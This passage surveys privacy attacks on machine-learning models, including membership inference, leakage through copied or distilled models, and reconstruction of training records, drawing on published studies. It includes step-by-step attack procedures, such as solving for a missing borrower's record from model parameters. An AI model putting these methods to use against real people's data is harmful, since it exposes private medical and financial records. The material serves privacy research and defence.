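Attacks that use many shadow models are hard to test on language models, because training even one language model is expensive. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 shadow models on web text for *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025). The models had between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. The largest training sets had about 50 million documents, whereas earlier studies used fewer than 100,000. Each model trained on a random half of a fixed pool of documents, so members and non-members were the same kind of text.

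Under typical conditions, in which a model goes through its training data once and larger models get proportionally more data, LiRA ranked a random member above a random non-member 55% to 70% of the time across the main range of model sizes. Guessing would give 50%. The results showed no steady trend with size. The best, 69.9%, was on a model with 85 million parameters, and the largest model gave 55.3%. Adding shadow models helped only up to a point, and going from 256 to 512 changed almost nothing.

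LiRA did better when models trained on the same text more than once. When a model made two passes over half of a data set, LiRA ranked the member higher 74% of the time, compared with 62% for a model that made one pass over the whole set. For another model, ten passes raised the figure from 57% to 80%. Larger models trained on the same amount of data were also easier to attack. Commercial models are far larger than any of these, so we can't get a figure for them from this study, but the results suggest that a single pass over a huge data set leaves most documents hard to identify.

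To check the verdicts on individual documents, Hayes and colleagues then trained 127 copies of a model on the same 500,000 or so documents, changing only the random choices that set the training order, and attacked each copy with LiRA. The overall ranking figure stayed close to 75%. But at a false-positive rate of 2%, the verdicts on 18% of the members were statistically indistinguishable from coin tosses, with LiRA flagging each document in about half of the copies. If instability is defined more loosely, as being flagged in roughly 28% to 72% of copies, 40% of the members had unstable verdicts. The training order probably explains part of this, since documents that came late in training were easier to identify.

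Hayes and colleagues argue that when an attack would flag a member document in only about half of training runs, a correct flag reflects accidents of one run and isn't reliable evidence of membership. That may be too harsh, because a flag can still be informative if the attack rarely flags similar non-members. If a member has a 50% chance of being flagged and a similar non-member has a 2% chance, a flag multiplies the odds of membership by 25. But the attack's false positive rate is an average over all non-members, and the rate for similar ones could be higher.

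These results may also understate what a better attack could do. LiRA normally averages the model's loss over all the words in a document, which ignores how the losses on different words are related. For example, the losses on two words may tend to rise and fall together because some models know the topic better than others, so a low average might mean only that the target knows the topic. If training on the document lowers the loss on just one of the words, comparing the two losses is more revealing. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models*, Rossi, Aerni and colleagues (2025) modified LiRA to account for these relationships and flagged up to 87.5 times as many members at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. They tested a small model trained from scratch and a larger one they trained further on new text, so the gain may not carry over to a large model's original training data.

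### Tests that detect dates

Many studies of commercial-scale models report much better results than Hayes and colleagues found. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, say that when attacks on language models seem to work, it is usually because a badly designed experiment lets the attack take a shortcut.

The shortcut often comes from dates. Researchers who can't see a model's training data need documents that are certainly non-members, so they take ones published after the developer stopped collecting data and compare them with older documents. But a model predicts an article about a 2021 election more easily than one about a 2024 election, because it has trained on plenty of other text about the 2021 election. An attack that picks out the older article may have detected only its date. Changes in topic or writing style can have the same effect.

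One way to check a benchmark is to train a classifier on the documents alone, without querying the target. If it can separate the supposed members from the non-members, the benchmark can't show that an attack detects membership. Earlier work that Hayes and colleagues cite found that attacks that scored about 80% on benchmarks of this kind often barely beat guessing in controlled tests.

### Membership as proof

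Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that better benchmarks won't let a newspaper prove in court that a company trained on its article. The newspaper has to show that its test would rarely give a false positive, which means estimating how often the test would flag this article if the company had trained the same model without it. Nobody outside the company knows the rest of the training data or the exact procedure, and retraining a large model would cost too much anyway.

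A newspaper can't reliably estimate the false-positive rate for its article by testing the model on other articles. Suppose half of all models trained without the article would have a low loss on it, but none would have a low loss on any of the comparison articles. The newspaper would measure a false-positive rate of zero when the true rate for its article is 50%.

One proposed improvement is to compare documents published just before and just after the developer's cut-off date, because they are much more alike. This can help only with documents from that short period. The developer may also have last collected the newspaper's site a year before that date, in which case none of the tested articles would be members.

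Another proposal is to compare the published text with unpublished drafts. But drafts are usually less polished, and publishing a book leads other people to write about it. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked Harry Potter's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. Even if a developer removed every excerpt of the books from its training data, its model would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne", because it would have trained on reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles about the books. A test that compared the two versions would wrongly indicate that the developer had trained on the books.

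There are no reviews of Reyes's hospital stay, and an investigator can train models as small as the hospital's. But he still has to guess at the hospital's other records and its training method, so his estimate of the false-positive rate is only as good as those guesses.

Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks frequently flag non-members that closely resemble a member. If an auditor accused a company of unlawfully using sensitive data, the company could demonstrate this in court and discredit the auditor. If the hospital trained on the record of another patient with nearly the same age, diagnoses and treatment, the attack might flag Reyes too, even with a false-positive rate of 0.1% across patients in general. Rezaei and Liu conclude that the attacks can find groups of similar records that a model has memorised, but can't reliably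 identify which record in the group the model trained on.

### Evidence that would stand up better

A publisher can avoid the need to retrain anything by planting a random code in its work before the developer collects it. Suppose a newspaper draws one of 1,000 codes at random and hides it in an article's web page. Later it measures the model's loss on each of the 1,000 codes. If the model didn't train on the page, the real code is no different from the other 999 and is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The chance that it comes in the top 10 is therefore 1%, whatever else the model trained on. In general, for a cut-off at place k among N possible codes:

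FPR ≤ k / N

For this, Zhang and colleagues require a truly random draw. They also require that the code not influence anything else on the web, so a meaningless string works better than a memorable phrase. The method can't help with articles that are already online, and the developer might strip out hidden codes while keeping the text. The newspaper also needs the model's probabilities, which few commercial language models now return.

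A watermark in the text itself is harder to remove. The publisher uses a secret random key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, then words the text to slightly favour green. A model that trains on enough of this text picks up the preference, and the publisher can test for it by counting green words in the model's answers. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a passage expected to have about 9 green words by chance had 28, which has a probability of about 7 in 100 trillion. They report that detection can be highly confident when only 5% of the training text has the watermark. Getting a model to reproduce a long, distinctive passage word for word is also strong evidence, and requires no preparation.

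Publishers often want to know about a whole archive, and weak signals from many articles can add up. Suppose an attack's scores are normally distributed, and it ranks a member above a non-member only 55% of the time. The attack is nearly useless for judging one article, but with 1,000 members and 1,000 comparable non-members, the two groups' average scores would differ by about four standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance. The survey by Wu and Cao describes a similar method. An investigator runs several attacks on the suspect collection and on documents known to be non-members, trains a classifier on part of the results to tell the two collections apart, and tests it on the rest.

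Averaging also magnifies any other difference between the collections. A slight difference in date or topic, too small to matter for one article, would show up as clearly as membership does over a thousand, and Wu and Cao warn that the method may have a high false-positive rate for this reason. The argument by Zhang and colleagues applies to collections as well as single documents. Random selection could get around it. If a publisher tossed a coin for each new article to decide whether to put it online, the withheld articles would be a fair comparison group, provided that nobody quoted or discussed the published ones. Few publishers would agree to hold back half their work, so hidden codes are a more practical way to use random selection.

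### Faked members

An accuser could also alter a picture to make it look like training data. In *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026), Gao, Zhou and colleagues altered pictures that a model hadn't trained on, using changes too small for people to notice and chosen to raise the model's confidence in the correct answer. Several kinds of membership attack, including LiRA, then tended to classify the pictures as members. One altered picture can mislead many attacks because nearly all of them rely on that confidence.

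The model's loss tended to respond less to further small changes in doctored pictures than in real members, even members with the same confidence. Gao and colleagues used this difference to detect fakes and to build more robust versions of the attacks. The strongest faking and detection methods both need the model's parameters, but the researchers also describe a slightly weaker detector that estimates this sensitivity from queries alone.

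The study covered only image models. For a medical scan, a simple precaution is to test the clinic's archived copy instead of one the accuser supplies.

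## What a copied model gives away about the original training data

An investigator who has copied the hospital's model can study the copy for as long as he likes without sending the hospital another query. The copy was trained only on the hospital's answers, not on patients' records, but it can still reveal information about the patients. Whether it does depends largely on what kind of model he copied and how much the original overfitted.

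### Models that store training records

Ordinary logistic regression reduces its training data to a few weights. Kernel logistic regression keeps some of the training records and compares each new case with them. For each possible answer, it calculates a total:

t = b + α₁K(x, x₁) + α₂K(x, x₂) + …

Here x is the new case, x₁ and x₂ are stored training records, α₁ and α₂ are their weights, and K measures how similar two records are. An outsider who solves for the unknowns in this formula recovers the records as well as the weights.

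Suppose the lender's model has one input, income in units of 10,000, and stores a single past borrower. The intercept b is zero, and the similarity is e^(−(x − x₁)²). An applicant who earns 30,000 gets a score of 0.846, and one who earns 40,000 gets 0.801. Undoing the squeezing gives totals of 1.70 and 1.39. Their ratio, about 1.22, doesn't depend on the weight, and only a stored income of 3.4 would produce it, so the outsider can tell that the lender trained on somebody who earned 34,000.

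Tramèr and colleagues tried this on 64-pixel pictures of handwritten digits. Their first model stored 20 training pictures chosen at random. It had 1,490 unknowns: the pictures' 1,280 pixels, 200 weights (one per picture for each of the ten digits) and ten intercepts. Each query returned ten probabilities, which gave ten equations, and they solved a system of 50,000 equations. They started the search from random pixels, as an attacker who had never seen the training data would have to. They compared five of the stored pictures with the closest recovered ones, which clearly showed individual training examples.

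The experiments assumed that the attacker knew how many pictures the model stored. Guessing too high does little harm, because an extra picture with a weight of zero doesn't change the model's answers. Guessing too low loses the individual pictures. The second model stored all 1,257 training pictures, and copying it with only ten produced what looked like the average of each digit.

No prediction service offered kernel logistic regression in 2016, but other models also store training records. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its whole training set and predicts by finding the most similar cases. Kernel support vector machines store the records that determine the boundary between classes, and standard Gaussian-process models store the whole training set. A company that uses one of these models should assume a good enough copy contains some of its customers' data.

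### Faces from a copied recogniser

Most models don't store training records, but a copy can still make model inversion easier. This attack, which Fredrikson and colleagues used on face recognisers, searches for the input that makes a model most confident in a chosen answer. The attacker picks a name and adjusts the pixels of a picture to maximise the model's probability for that name. Without the model's parameters, he has to send queries to find out which way to change each pixel.

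Tramèr and colleagues used a face recogniser trained on photographs of 40 people, with 10,304 pixels per photograph. Inverting it directly takes about 20,600 queries per person, or about 800,000 for all 40. They instead copied the model first, using 41,216 queries, a tenth of the number of weights it contained. The copy's probabilities differed from the original's by around 0.001. Inverting the copy took seconds per face, needed no further queries, and produced faces that looked the same as those from the original.

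Copying this model took as many queries as inverting it directly for two people, so copying saves queries for an attacker who wants three or more faces. The attacker can also send all the queries in one batch, whereas direct inversion has to wait for some answers before choosing the next queries. The researchers estimated that direct inversion would have taken 16 hours for all 40 people. The copy took ten hours of computing and less than an hour of queries.

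*Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) describes the result of inversion as an average representation of the inputs that share an answer, so the recovered faces are not photographs from the training set. In a face recogniser, those inputs all show one person, who can be recognised from the average. Inverting the hospital's model for gallbladder removal would give the investigator a typical gallbladder patient. A model trained without Daniel Reyes would give nearly the same result, so the result would reveal nothing about him in particular. Recovering an actual record usually takes a different attack, often one that uses the target's own parameters.

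### Testing membership on a surrogate

If the hospital's model is unusually confident about Reyes because it trained on his record, a close copy may be too. An exact copy gives the same answers as the original, so the investigator can test it just as well. An approximate copy may lose some of the difference between members and non-members.

Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *LoMime*, measured how much survives when the target returns only labels. The label-only attack of Choquette-Choo and colleagues needs about 10,000 queries for each record it tests. Running it on a surrogate replaces these with a single round of copying:

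1. The attacker collects some records like the target's, about a tenth as many as it trained on, and trains a first surrogate on the target's labels for them.
2. He improves the surrogate by active learning, using randomly altered versions of these records as queries. From those that the surrogate is least sure about, he picks a varied set close to cases where the surrogate and the target disagree.
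3. He runs the label-only membership test on the surrogate, with a cut-off that he has set using random records.

The table shows how often the attack ranked a random member above a random non-member, first on the surrogate and then on the target.

| Target's training data | Queries used for copying | Fidelity | On the surrogate | On the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places visited | 10,000 | 76.9% | 83.6% | 89.2% |
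| Places visited | 100,000 | 91.3% | 89.6% | 89.2% |
| Shopping | 100,000 | 72.7% | 71.5% | 87.3% |
| Shopping | 1,000,000 | 96.2% | 86.5% | 87.3% |
| Texas hospital stays | 100,000 | 78.0% | 71.6% | 84.2% |
| Texas hospital stays | 1,000,000 | 88.6% | 81.1% | 84.2% |

With enough queries, the surrogates revealed nearly as much about the training data as the targets did. A million queries would be enough to test only 100 people directly, so copying suits someone who wants to test a whole population. Testing Reyes alone would take about 100 times fewer queries with the direct attack. Attacks on the hospital copies also still worked noticeably less well than attacks on the target at low false-positive rates, which matter most for a claim about one patient.

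Oksuz and colleagues deliberately overfitted the target models, which were right about nearly all their training records but only 54% to 66% of new ones, so copies of them could reveal a lot about the training data. The paper describes the test as flagging records close to the border between answers, although Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that training records tend to lie further from it. This is probably a slip, since the researchers ran the attack with a standard software library and it worked.

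Their copying method builds on *Marich* (2023), which reported that membership tests on its copies agreed with tests on the target more often than tests on rival methods' copies did.

### Using each attack to improve the other

Membership inference can also improve the copy, because a target's answers on its own training records seem to be especially useful for copying it. Xiao (2025), in *A Study on Learning-based Model Extraction Attacks and Defense Methods*, copied an image classifier using three pools of 25,000 pictures. Fidelity was 90.3% when none of the pictures came from the target's training data, 91.3% when half did and 92.3% when all did.

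Xiao therefore ran a membership test on the copy after each round of queries and sent the target the pictures that looked most like members. Xiao also gave answers about likely members extra weight when training the copy. In the best case, 16,000 queries produced a copy with 94% fidelity, compared with 83% for the same method without membership tests. Up to 84% of the pictures that the test flagged were members, compared with 75% for the attack from *ML-Leaks*.

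These gains relied on a pool that contained all 50,000 of the target's training pictures. When it contained none, fidelity rose only from 76% to 79%. The other 100,000 pictures in the pool came from a different collection, so the membership test may have partly learned to tell the two collections apart. The copy also trained on the target's answers about many of the members, so the experiment doesn't show that a copy leaks records it wasn't trained on.

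### How a student learns about records it never saw

Distillation allows a cleaner test, because researchers can give the teacher and the student separate data. Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, did this with photographs, shopping records, hospital stays and text. They adapted LiRA by training a student from each shadow model and comparing the students' scores instead of the shadow models' scores. To use this method on a copy of the hospital's model, the investigator would have to copy each of his shadow models with the same queries he had used to copy the hospital's model.

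On average, the students leaked less than their teachers, but many records gained almost no protection. For the least protected 5% of records, the attack's accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points on the photographs, 5 on the shopping records and 4 on the hospital stays. Records that were more exposed in the teacher also tended to be more exposed in the student.

Information about a training record reaches the student through the teacher's answers about other records. In one example, training on a photograph of a red parrot made the teacher slightly more likely to predict "bird" for other pictures with similar reds, even when they showed something else. Using only the teacher's predictions on ten other pictures, two of them birds, Jagielski and colleagues could tell with 73% accuracy whether the parrot was in the training data. A student trained on such predictions learns the same tendency.

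A student can't in principle leak more about the teacher's data than the teacher does, because anyone with access to the teacher could train the student. But the student can make the information easier to find. The researchers' attack on students did better than their attack on the teacher's answers to the student's queries, even though all the student's information about the teacher's data came from those answers.

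The choice of queries also affects how much a copy reveals. When Jagielski and colleagues put back near-duplicate pictures that they had removed from the data, teacher records with a near-duplicate among the student's pictures became more exposed. The detail in the teacher's answers had a milder effect. Sharpening the teacher's probabilities, so that nearly all the weight fell on the top answer, cut the share of members flagged at a 0.1% false-positive rate to about a quarter of the share flagged with flattened probabilities. This suggests that a copy made from labels alone would usually reveal less about the training data, though the label-only surrogates of Oksuz and colleagues still revealed a lot.

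### Language-model students

Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, trained teacher language models of up to 7 billion parameters on 5,500 private examples of instructions and replies. They then distilled each teacher into smaller students with six different methods, using another 5,500 examples from the same collection. Most of their seven attacks ranked members above non-members roughly 90% of the time on the teachers. The best result on a student was 83%, and the averages for three GPT-2 students of different sizes were 58% to 61%. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the attacks found only 6% to 7% of members through these three students, which is little better than guessing. Smaller students leaked less, probably because they could store less detail.

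Students could also repeat private text. The researchers gave both models the start of private examples, and for 11% of the examples the student reproduced as many of the remaining tokens as the teacher did. The kinds of text that students repeated most differed from the kinds that membership tests detected best. Classification tasks were among the most likely to be repeated word for word but were hard to detect, while creative writing was among the easiest to detect.

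A student model's memorisation of a text doesn't always come from its teacher. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026), most of the examples that one student memorised were easy ones that a baseline trained on the real data also memorised. But the student also inherited some difficult examples from its teacher that the baseline had not memorised.

Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, found a stronger effect. Their student translation models were not trained directly on the original data, yet they memorised more of it than models of the same size that were. The students produced 3.4% more exact matches and scored 57% higher on a measure of how much text an attacker could extract. This is compatible with the limit on what students can leak, because the students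 were compared with other small models, not with their teachers.

Cui, Zhang and Pei (2025), in *On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation*, report that membership attacks were about equally accurate on teachers and students across 12 pairs of language models. But they counted the teacher's training data as the student's too, and they picked non-members from data released after the models. The attacks could therefore have detected differences in date or topic rather than membership, as in the benchmarks that Puerto and colleagues criticise.

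A student can also leak material that only the teacher saw during distillation. In on-policy distillation, a recent method, the student writes an answer and the teacher suggests what each next token should have been. The teacher may see a reference answer that the student never receives, such as a doctor's confidential notes on a case. Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026), in *Leaky Students*, had 15 such students write new answers and compared the token probabilities with those from eight models trained without the tested records. Their attack ranked records used in training above unused ones 87.5% of the time on average. The best earlier attack on each student reached 61.4% when most of the earlier attacks tested the reference answer, and 82.6% when they used the newly written answers. Most of the improvement therefore came from using the students' new answers.

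Lu and colleagues gave their attacker the full record, the teacher, the training settings and similar data, which few outsiders would have. Their result also applies to records used in the distillation, not to those used to train the teacher. None of these experiments shows how much of a commercial chatbot's original training data a competitor's copy would reveal. A chatbot's developer trains on much more text than 5,500 examples, usually with far less repetition, and the copier sees only the replies to its own prompts.

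### When a copy should reveal little

A copied model can reveal which records the original was trained on only if the original responds differently to those records. *Differentially Private Counterfactuals via Functional Mechanism* (2022) describes membership tests, which check whether a record was in the training data, on models copied from a service that explained its decisions. The tests worked on shopping records and hospital stays but almost failed on the other data sets, perhaps because the original models were less overfitted there. An exact copy of a lender's logistic regression with a dozen weights, trained on a million loans, would probably reveal almost nothing about any one borrower.

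Training records are also harder to identify from a copy that matches its target poorly. With 10,000 queries, the shopping and hospital surrogates of Oksuz and colleagues matched their targets on 59% and 55% of cases, and the attack on them was barely better than guessing. An auditor's readable copy, with one smooth curve per input, should reveal less than a neural network that imitates the target closely, because a smooth curve can capture little that is peculiar to one borrower. But a copy's overall fidelity doesn't show how well it matches the target on one unusual record, so an investigator can't treat a negative result from a surrogate as proof that the target wasn't trained on that record.

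### Tracing a copy back to its data

*Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) combines weak evidence from many records to help a company prove that its model was stolen. The company takes some of its private training records and some public ones, and adds random noise to each until the suspect model changes its answer. The amount of noise needed indicates how far the record lies from the border between answers. If the private records lie unusually far from it compared with the public ones, the suspect model probably learned from the company's data, either directly or through the company's model.

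The test needed only ten private records to detect copies made by querying a model trained on CIFAR-10 pictures. Whether the copier had received probabilities or only labels, the chance of such a result from an innocent model was around 1 in 10,000. On CIFAR-100, the chance was around 1 in 10, so the evidence was too weak to support an accusation. *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models* (2022) reports a similar trace in stolen encoders, which are models that turn an input into a list of numbers for other models to use.

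Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* that the test can wrongly indicate theft. It flagged, with high confidence, models that other people had trained independently on different records from the same source. A positive result may therefore mean only that two companies trained on similar data. A thief could also escape detection by training on the stolen data in a way that made the model resistant to small changes in its inputs, though this lowered the model's accuracy by 6 to 13 percentage points.

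Szyller and colleagues proved that, for simple linear models, the company can avoid false accusations only by testing a large share of its private records, which reveals them to whoever runs the suspect model. For neural networks, their analysis suggests that even revealing all the records would not be enough.

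## Reconstructing whole training records

To test whether the hospital trained its model on Daniel Reyes's record, an investigator needs a copy of the record. In a reconstruction attack, he has no copy and tries to work out from the model what the record says. This is much harder than a membership test because he has to recover every detail, not just answer yes or no. The most successful attacks start with a great deal of other information.

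### Solving for one missing borrower

Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, studied an attacker who knows every training record but one. This "informed adversary" also has the model's parameters and knows how the developer trained it. If the model is a logistic regression, the attacker can calculate the missing record exactly.

Training a logistic regression means finding the weights and intercept that make the total loss on the training records as small as possible. At that point, a tiny change to any weight no longer reduces the loss, so the effects of the individual records on each weight cancel out. One record's share of the effect on a weight is:

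share = (p − y) × x

Here p is the probability the model gives for that record, y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and x is the input that the weight multiplies. The intercept works like a weight whose input is always 1, so a record's share there is just p − y. Over the whole training set, the shares add up to zero for every weight and for the intercept:

Σ (p − y) × x = 0 and Σ (p − y) = 0

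Suppose the lender's model predicts default from one input, income in units of 10,000, and the attacker has every borrower's record except Maria Ortega's. He runs the known records through the model and adds up their shares, which come to −0.6 for the income weight and −0.2 for the intercept. The shares for each parameter sum to zero across all borrowers, so Ortega's must be 0.6 and 0.2. The first is the second times her income, so her income is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, or 30,000. Her intercept share, p − y, is positive, so y must be 0. She therefore repaid her loan, and the model had predicted a 20% risk that she would default.

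With a dozen inputs, the attacker divides each of the dozen shares by the same 0.2. If the lender penalised large weights during training, a common way to reduce overfitting, the penalty adds a term to each sum, which the attacker can calculate and subtract.

Balle and colleagues point out that the attack works whether or not the model overfits. Most membership tests look for records that the model fits unusually well, but the sums in this attack balance only if every record is included, even the most ordinary borrower's.

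The attacker needs very precise parameters. With 10,000 other borrowers who each have about a 20% risk of default, an error of 0.0001 in the intercept would change the sum of the known shares by about 0.16, nearly as large as Ortega's share. Rounding the weights to three decimal places would probably make the attack fail. But even if the lender doesn't publish the weights, an outsider who gets precise confidence scores can solve for them with a few queries.

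The attacker also needs to know all the other training records. If the attacker lacked two borrowers' records, a model with ten inputs would give 11 equations for 22 unknowns, because each borrower has ten inputs and a loan outcome.

### Turning a network's parameters into a picture

These equations don't help with a neural network, because its training usually involves random choices and doesn't end at a single best set of parameters. Balle and colleagues therefore trained a second network to do the reconstruction, using shadow models:

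1. The attacker collects extra records of the same kind as the missing one.
2. For each extra record, he trains a shadow model on all the known records plus that one. The shadow models' training sets differ from each other in a single record.
3. He trains a reconstructor network, which takes a shadow model's parameters as input and learns to output the extra record that went into it.
4. He feeds the real model's parameters to the reconstructor, which outputs a guess at the missing record.

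They tried this on small networks trained on 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST or 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. For each dataset they trained 1,000 target models, each with a different picture for the attacker to reconstruct. They measured error as the average squared difference between the pixels of the real and reconstructed pictures. For comparison, they measured the same error for the most similar picture the attacker already had. This is a strict standard, since a real attacker couldn't tell which picture that was.

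| Experiment | Error, digits | Error, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Most similar picture the attacker already has | 0.0232 | 0.0291 |
| Standard attack | 0.0089 | 0.0049 |
| Target trained for more passes over the data | 0.0121 | 0.0094 |
| Attacker sees only some of the layers | 0.0124 | 0.0257 |
| Attacker sees only the target's outputs | 0.0110 | 0.0198 |
| Target built with ReLU neurons | 0.0182 | 0.0324 |
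| Attacker doesn't know the starting parameters | 0.0695 | 0.0931 |

On the digits, the standard attack's error was well under half that of the most similar picture, and on the photographs it was about a sixth. The target models had hardly overfitted, but the photograph classifiers were only about 40% accurate. To beat the most similar picture, the attacker needed about 8,000 shadow models for the digits and 10,000 for the photographs.

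The attack failed completely when the attacker didn't know the random parameters from which the target's training had started. Balle and colleagues tried to fix this with 5 million shadow models, 500 for each of 10,000 pictures, but the error didn't improve. They suspect nothing would help. When they trained 1,000 models with a particular digit and 1,000 without it, all from different starting points, the two groups' losses on that digit were almost the same, because the random differences between the models hid the effect of one record.

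An attacker might still know the starting parameters if the developer began with a public model or published training code that always generates the same "random" numbers.

Other conditions mattered less. An attacker who saw only the target's raw outputs, before they were converted to probabilities, could still reconstruct pictures by querying it with 200 images of digits or 500 photographs. Increasing the number of known photographs from 5,000 to 50,000 did not protect the missing one. The extra pictures could come from another collection, CIFAR-100. ReLU neurons made the attack harder, probably because the missing picture had no effect on more than 60% of the target's weights.

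Simple photographs with plain backgrounds were the easiest to reconstruct. Unusual records are the most exposed to membership tests, but Balle and colleagues suggest that they may be harder to reconstruct because they are unlike anything the reconstructor has learned to produce. A hospital that protected only the patients who ranked highest on a membership test could therefore miss some whose records are easy to reconstruct.

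### Why anyone studies such a strong attacker

An outsider is unlikely to have the records of 9,999 of a hospital's 10,000 patients, and Balle and colleagues call their attacker unrealistic. They study this attacker because a defence that works here will also stop anyone who knows less. The same assumption about what an attacker knows is implicit in differential privacy. The developer has all the records, so it can also run the attack itself by leaving one out, training the shadow models and checking how much of that record the attack recovers.

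Anyone who can reconstruct a record accurately can also tell which of two candidate records the developer used, so a defence that prevents an informed attacker from telling the candidates apart also prevents accurate reconstruction. The reverse isn't true. In experiments, some differential privacy settings too weak to stop membership tests still stopped reconstruction attacks.

The experiments also suggest that knowing the starting parameters may matter more to the attacker than knowing the other records. On the digits, a reconstructor trained with one set of known pictures could reconstruct pictures from models trained on an entirely different set.

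Reconstruction is much harder for an attacker who has only the parameters and no idea what the data look like. *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) examines an earlier attack that searches for a set of training records to explain a trained network's parameters. Under certain assumptions about the data, infinitely many sets fit, and some are arbitrarily far from the real one. In experiments on artificial data and CIFAR pictures, the attack became less accurate as the attacker knew less about the data's possible range of values.

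### Comparing a model before and after an update

Companies often update a model by training it further on newly collected records. An outsider who queries the model before and after an update can learn something about the new records from how its answers differ. Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Updates-Leak* without access to the model's parameters.

Suppose the hospital updates its model every month. The attacker sends it the same 100 test records before and after an update and subtracts the first set of scores from the second. If the model scores ten procedures for each patient, he gets 1,000 differences. He then trains a shadow model on similar records and makes 10,000 versions of it, each updated with a different new record, noting how the scores change. Finally, he trains a network on these examples to reconstruct the new record from the differences.

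When the update contained a single record, the attack identified its category 96% of the time for CIFAR-10 photographs and 68% of the time for digits, where guessing would be right about 10% of the time. On records of how often Instagram users visited places in New York, it was right 97% of the time, compared with 29% for guessing. The attack also reconstructed the records. A random record of the right category had more than twice the error of the reconstruction for the photographs and the places, but only 22% more for the digits.

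Reconstructing an update of 100 records was much harder. Salem and colleagues generated 20,000 candidate records, sorted them into 100 groups of similar ones and kept the most central record from each group. They compared the results with the average of all the attacker's own records in the right category. The average had 60% more error than the attack for photographs, 14% more for places and 5.5% more for digits. For a photograph of an aeroplane, the closest candidates showed a blurry plane on a blue background, which would match many aeroplane photographs. With 100 digits in the update, the attacker learned little beyond what a typical digit looks like.

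The experiments assumed that the attacker had data like the target model's, knew the model's design and knew how many records the update contained. The researchers report that they could relax the first two assumptions. Each update used only new records and a single pass of training. The researchers didn't test updates of more than 100 records, but a hospital might add thousands at a time.

This attacker doesn't need to know the random starting parameters that the informed attacker relied on, probably because he has seen the model's answers from just before the update, and subtracting them from the new answers removes most of what the old and new models have in common.

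### Classifiers trained on a few dozen pictures

Many developers take a large public network, keep most of it unchanged, and train only its last layer or two on their own data. This is called transfer learning and is useful when data are scarce. In *Vulnerability of Transfer-Learned Neural Networks to Data Reconstruction Attacks in Small-Data Regime*, Maciazek and Allison (2025) attacked classifiers trained this way on 10 to 40 pictures.

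The attacker has the classifier's parameters and knows its training method, the number of training pictures and what kind of pictures they were, but he doesn't know any of the pictures or the random numbers used in training. He trains 2.56 million shadow models, each on a different small sample, which is feasible because he trains only their last layers. He then trains a reconstructor network on the shadow models' parameters. This step took up to 72 hours on a single graphics card. For digits and photographs, he also tells the reconstructor which category of picture to produce.

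A reconstruction counts as successful if it is close enough to one of the training pictures. This can happen by luck, and is more likely to when the training set is larger. Suppose an attacker always outputs the same typical 7, which is close to 5% of all handwritten 7s. If the target model was trained on 100 handwritten 7s, the chance that at least one is close is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%, even though the attacker never looked at the model. Maciazek and Allison therefore measured the false-positive rate, which is how often a reconstruction made from unrelated parameters would also count as successful. The table shows how often the attack succeeded when the test was strict enough to keep this rate at 1%.

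| Training pictures | Digits | Photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.1% | 21.7% | 38.5% |
| 40 | 5.2% | 4.5% | 4.3% |

With ten training pictures, the attack recovers real training data. With 40, it succeeds only about four or five times as often as chance, so an attacker with a single reconstruction should have little confidence in it. The number of pictures in each category seems to matter more than the total. The set of ten digits had one example of each numeral, and the set of 40 had four. The face classifiers learned to recognise one person, who appeared in one of the ten photographs or four of the 40. As a category grows, the reconstructor tends to produce a typical member of it instead of a particular picture.

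The researchers conclude that their attack is reliable only for very small training sets or very unbalanced ones. A hospital that adapts a public image model to recognise a rare disease from a handful of scans could have such a training set.

This attack worked even when the classifiers started from random parameters. Scattering those parameters more widely weakened it, but scattering them enough to stop it also made the classifiers much less accurate. Reconstructors trained on pictures from a different collection still succeeded 17% of the time with ten training photographs, at a false-positive rate of 4%.

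Maciazek and Allison gave their attacker the parameters, but in principle he might not need them. If he knows which public network the developer used and the service returns precise confidence scores, he can solve for the weights of a single new layer from those scores, because the layer is a multiclass logistic regression.

### Getting a language model to repeat its training data

An attacker doesn't have to train a reconstructor for a language model, because the model already produces records of the kind it was trained on. The attacker can generate a large amount of text with the model and look for memorised passages, but these are hard to tell apart from the rest of the output.

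The attacker then uses a membership test, which scores each generated passage for signs that it was in the training data, and checks the passages that score highest. The simplest score is the probability the target model assigns to the passage, but this ranks stock phrases and standard legal notices near the top, since any competent model can predict them easily. A better score compares this probability with the one a similar model assigns. If the target gives a long passage a probability of 1 in 10²⁰ and the other model gives it 1 in 10⁶⁰, the target was probably trained on it.

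Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, built several membership tests into this procedure to compare how they perform there and on conventional benchmarks. Their performance can reasonably be expected to differ, because benchmarks contain documents written by people, some of which the model gives low probabilities. In this procedure the model wrote every candidate, so it gives them all fairly high probabilities.

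Extraction and membership inference can also give different results on the same model. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) notes that successful extraction always shows that a text was in the training data, but a text can be in the training data without being extractable. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between the success of the two attacks in experiments with thousands of shadow models, so a developer can't measure one as a substitute for the other.

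### Memory or a good guess

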